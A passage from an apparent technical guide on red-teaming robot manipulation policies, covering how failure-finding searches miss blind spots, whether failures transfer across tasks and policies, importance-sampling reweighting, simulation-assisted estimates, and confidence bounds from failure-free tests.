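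The programs also miss many weaknesses. Plumb and colleagues trained classifiers to have known blind spots by mislabelling certain training images. The best program found 88% of the blind spots in simple drawings of shapes but only 48% in photographs, even though the photograph test was more lenient. All the programs did worse on photographs when a classifier had several blind spots or when a blind spot was very specific. A robot policy probably has many weaknesses, some of them narrow, so a short list of findings doesn't mean few remain.

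### Trying other tasks, robots and policies

A condition that causes failure in one task may be harmless in another. Vincent and colleagues changed the colours of objects or surroundings in five simulated tasks, each with its own policy. The changes seriously hurt performance in two tasks but did little harm in the other three, and the researchers saw no obvious reason for the difference.

The number of tasks therefore matters more than the number of episodes in each. If hiding an object's near edge causes failures with the bowl, the tester should list the tasks in which this could happen, pick several at random and repeat the matched test in each. If the effect clearly appears in all of five randomly chosen tasks, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it would appear in at least 55% of the tasks on the list. Running forty more pairs with the same bowl would not show whether the effect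 appears in other tasks. If the feature behind the explanation is memorised from one training scene, the tester should expect the effect only in that scene.

Policies differ in which changes they can't handle, as the LIBERO-MOR results showed, and they can also fail at the same task in different ways. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies that had to put an energy bar on a tray. The policies succeeded in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts. One failed mostly because it didn't grasp the bar or dropped it early, while the other picked it up every time but sometimes put it in the wrong place or moved away from the tray.

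A warning signal that transfers between policies is only indirect evidence that they share a weakness. In *Foresight* (2026), a failure detector trained on π0.5's real episodes had an AUROC of 0.94 on the ACT policy, but one trained on ACT's episodes scored only 0.56 on π0.5. One possible reason is that π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes, and a detector trained without examples of recovery may classify it as failure. The tester has to run the second policy in the matched scenes to find out whether the failure itself transfers.

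A retrained policy needs the same check. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel et al., 2018) describes a search that runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where one fails and the other doesn't. The paper uses it to compare a new aircraft collision-avoidance system with the one it was replacing. A red team could use such a search to find scenes where a policy succeeded before retraining but fails afterward.

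### From the search to the failure rate in use

The share of tests that fail during a search mostly measures how good the search is at finding failures. FATE-VLA's guided search made GR00T-N1.6 fail in 65% of tests, while the same policy failed in 36% of random scenes. Neither figure is the failure rate a customer would see, because even random simulated scenes aren't a sample of real kitchens.

If the tester knows how often each kind of scene occurs in use, reweighting can correct the figure. Let p(θ) be the probability of scene θ in use and q(θ) the probability that the search picks it. With y = 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimate from n episodes is

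failure rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ yᵢ · p(θᵢ)/q(θᵢ).

Suppose the rim is hidden in 5% of scenes in deployment but in half of the scenes the search runs. In 200 search episodes, the policy fails in 60 of the 100 with the rim hidden and 20 of the 100 with it visible, or 40% overall. To estimate the failure rate in deployment, each hidden-rim failure gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and each visible-rim failure a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The estimate is (60 · 0.1 + 20 · 1.9)/200 = 22%.

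This works only if the search could have picked every kind of scene in which the policy might fail, and the tester knows how likely it was to pick each one. The calculation also has to include every episode, not just those the search stored. Q-DEG's optimiser draws its scenes from a known distribution, so reweighting might be possible, though the weights would have to account for its repairs. When GPT-4o writes the instructions, nobody knows how likely it was to write each one or how often a user would say it.

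Reweighting can also be very noisy. If 99% of the search's scenes had a hidden rim, each visible-rim episode would have a weight of 95, and one failure among them would raise the estimate by 47.5 points. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reduces this problem by adapting the sampling to produce failures in roughly their natural proportions. On four simulated systems, its estimates were more accurate than those from plain random sampling or earlier reweighting methods.

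A search meant to find failures that matter, rather than to estimate a failure rate, can favour likely scenes from the start. Lee and colleagues point out that some failure is almost always possible, since an oncoming car can swerve at the last moment and leave no escape, so their search looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. If camera tilts in use follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, a tilt of 2 degrees is about 55 times as likely as one of 6 degrees, so a failure at 2 degrees is the more useful finding. The probability of the most likely failure still doesn't give the total failure rate, because many unlikely failures can add up to more.

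A small random sample of real trials gives a more direct estimate, and simulation can make it more precise. In *SureSim*, a method from Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, the tester runs a few scenes both on the robot and in simulation, then runs many more in simulation alone. In its simplest form, the estimate is

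average of the extra simulations + average of (real − simulated) over the paired scenes.

If the success rate is 70% in the extra simulations, and in the paired scenes it is 55% on the robot and 65% in simulation, the estimate is 70 − (65 − 55) = 60%.

Badithela and colleagues tested this with 60 paired trials. With a correlation of 0.59 between real and simulated scores, the method cut the number of real trials needed to test π0 by over 20%. When they dropped the hardest of the four starting positions, both the correlation and the reduction in trials disappeared. The simulated scores evidently reflected which position was hard but not which objects were. The method also requires scenes drawn at random from those the robot will encounter in use, so a red team can't use the scenes its search has picked out.

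### What a test without failures proves

A policy that fails in 1% of episodes has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 299 episodes. 300 episodes without a failure therefore put a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1% on the policy's failure rate. For n episodes without a failure, the bound is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/n. One failure in 300 episodes would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

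The bound assumes 300 independent draws from the scenes in which the robot will be used. Thirty episodes in each of ten scenes don't meet this assumption. If a tenth of all scenes always caused failure, ten randomly chosen scenes would include none of them about 35% of the time, however often the tester repeated each one. A search that finds no failures also doesn't establish the bound, because it doesn't choose scenes at random from those in use. Lee and colleagues note that search methods of this kind generally can't prove that a system has no failures.

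The bound also stops applying when the robot is moved to a different environment. Suppose a policy fails 60% of the time when the bowl's rim is hidden and never otherwise, and the rim is hidden in one scene in 200. Its overall failure rate is 0.3%, and it would complete 300 test episodes without failing about 41% of the time. In a kitchen where cartons hide the rim in one scene in five, the same policy would fail 12% of the time.
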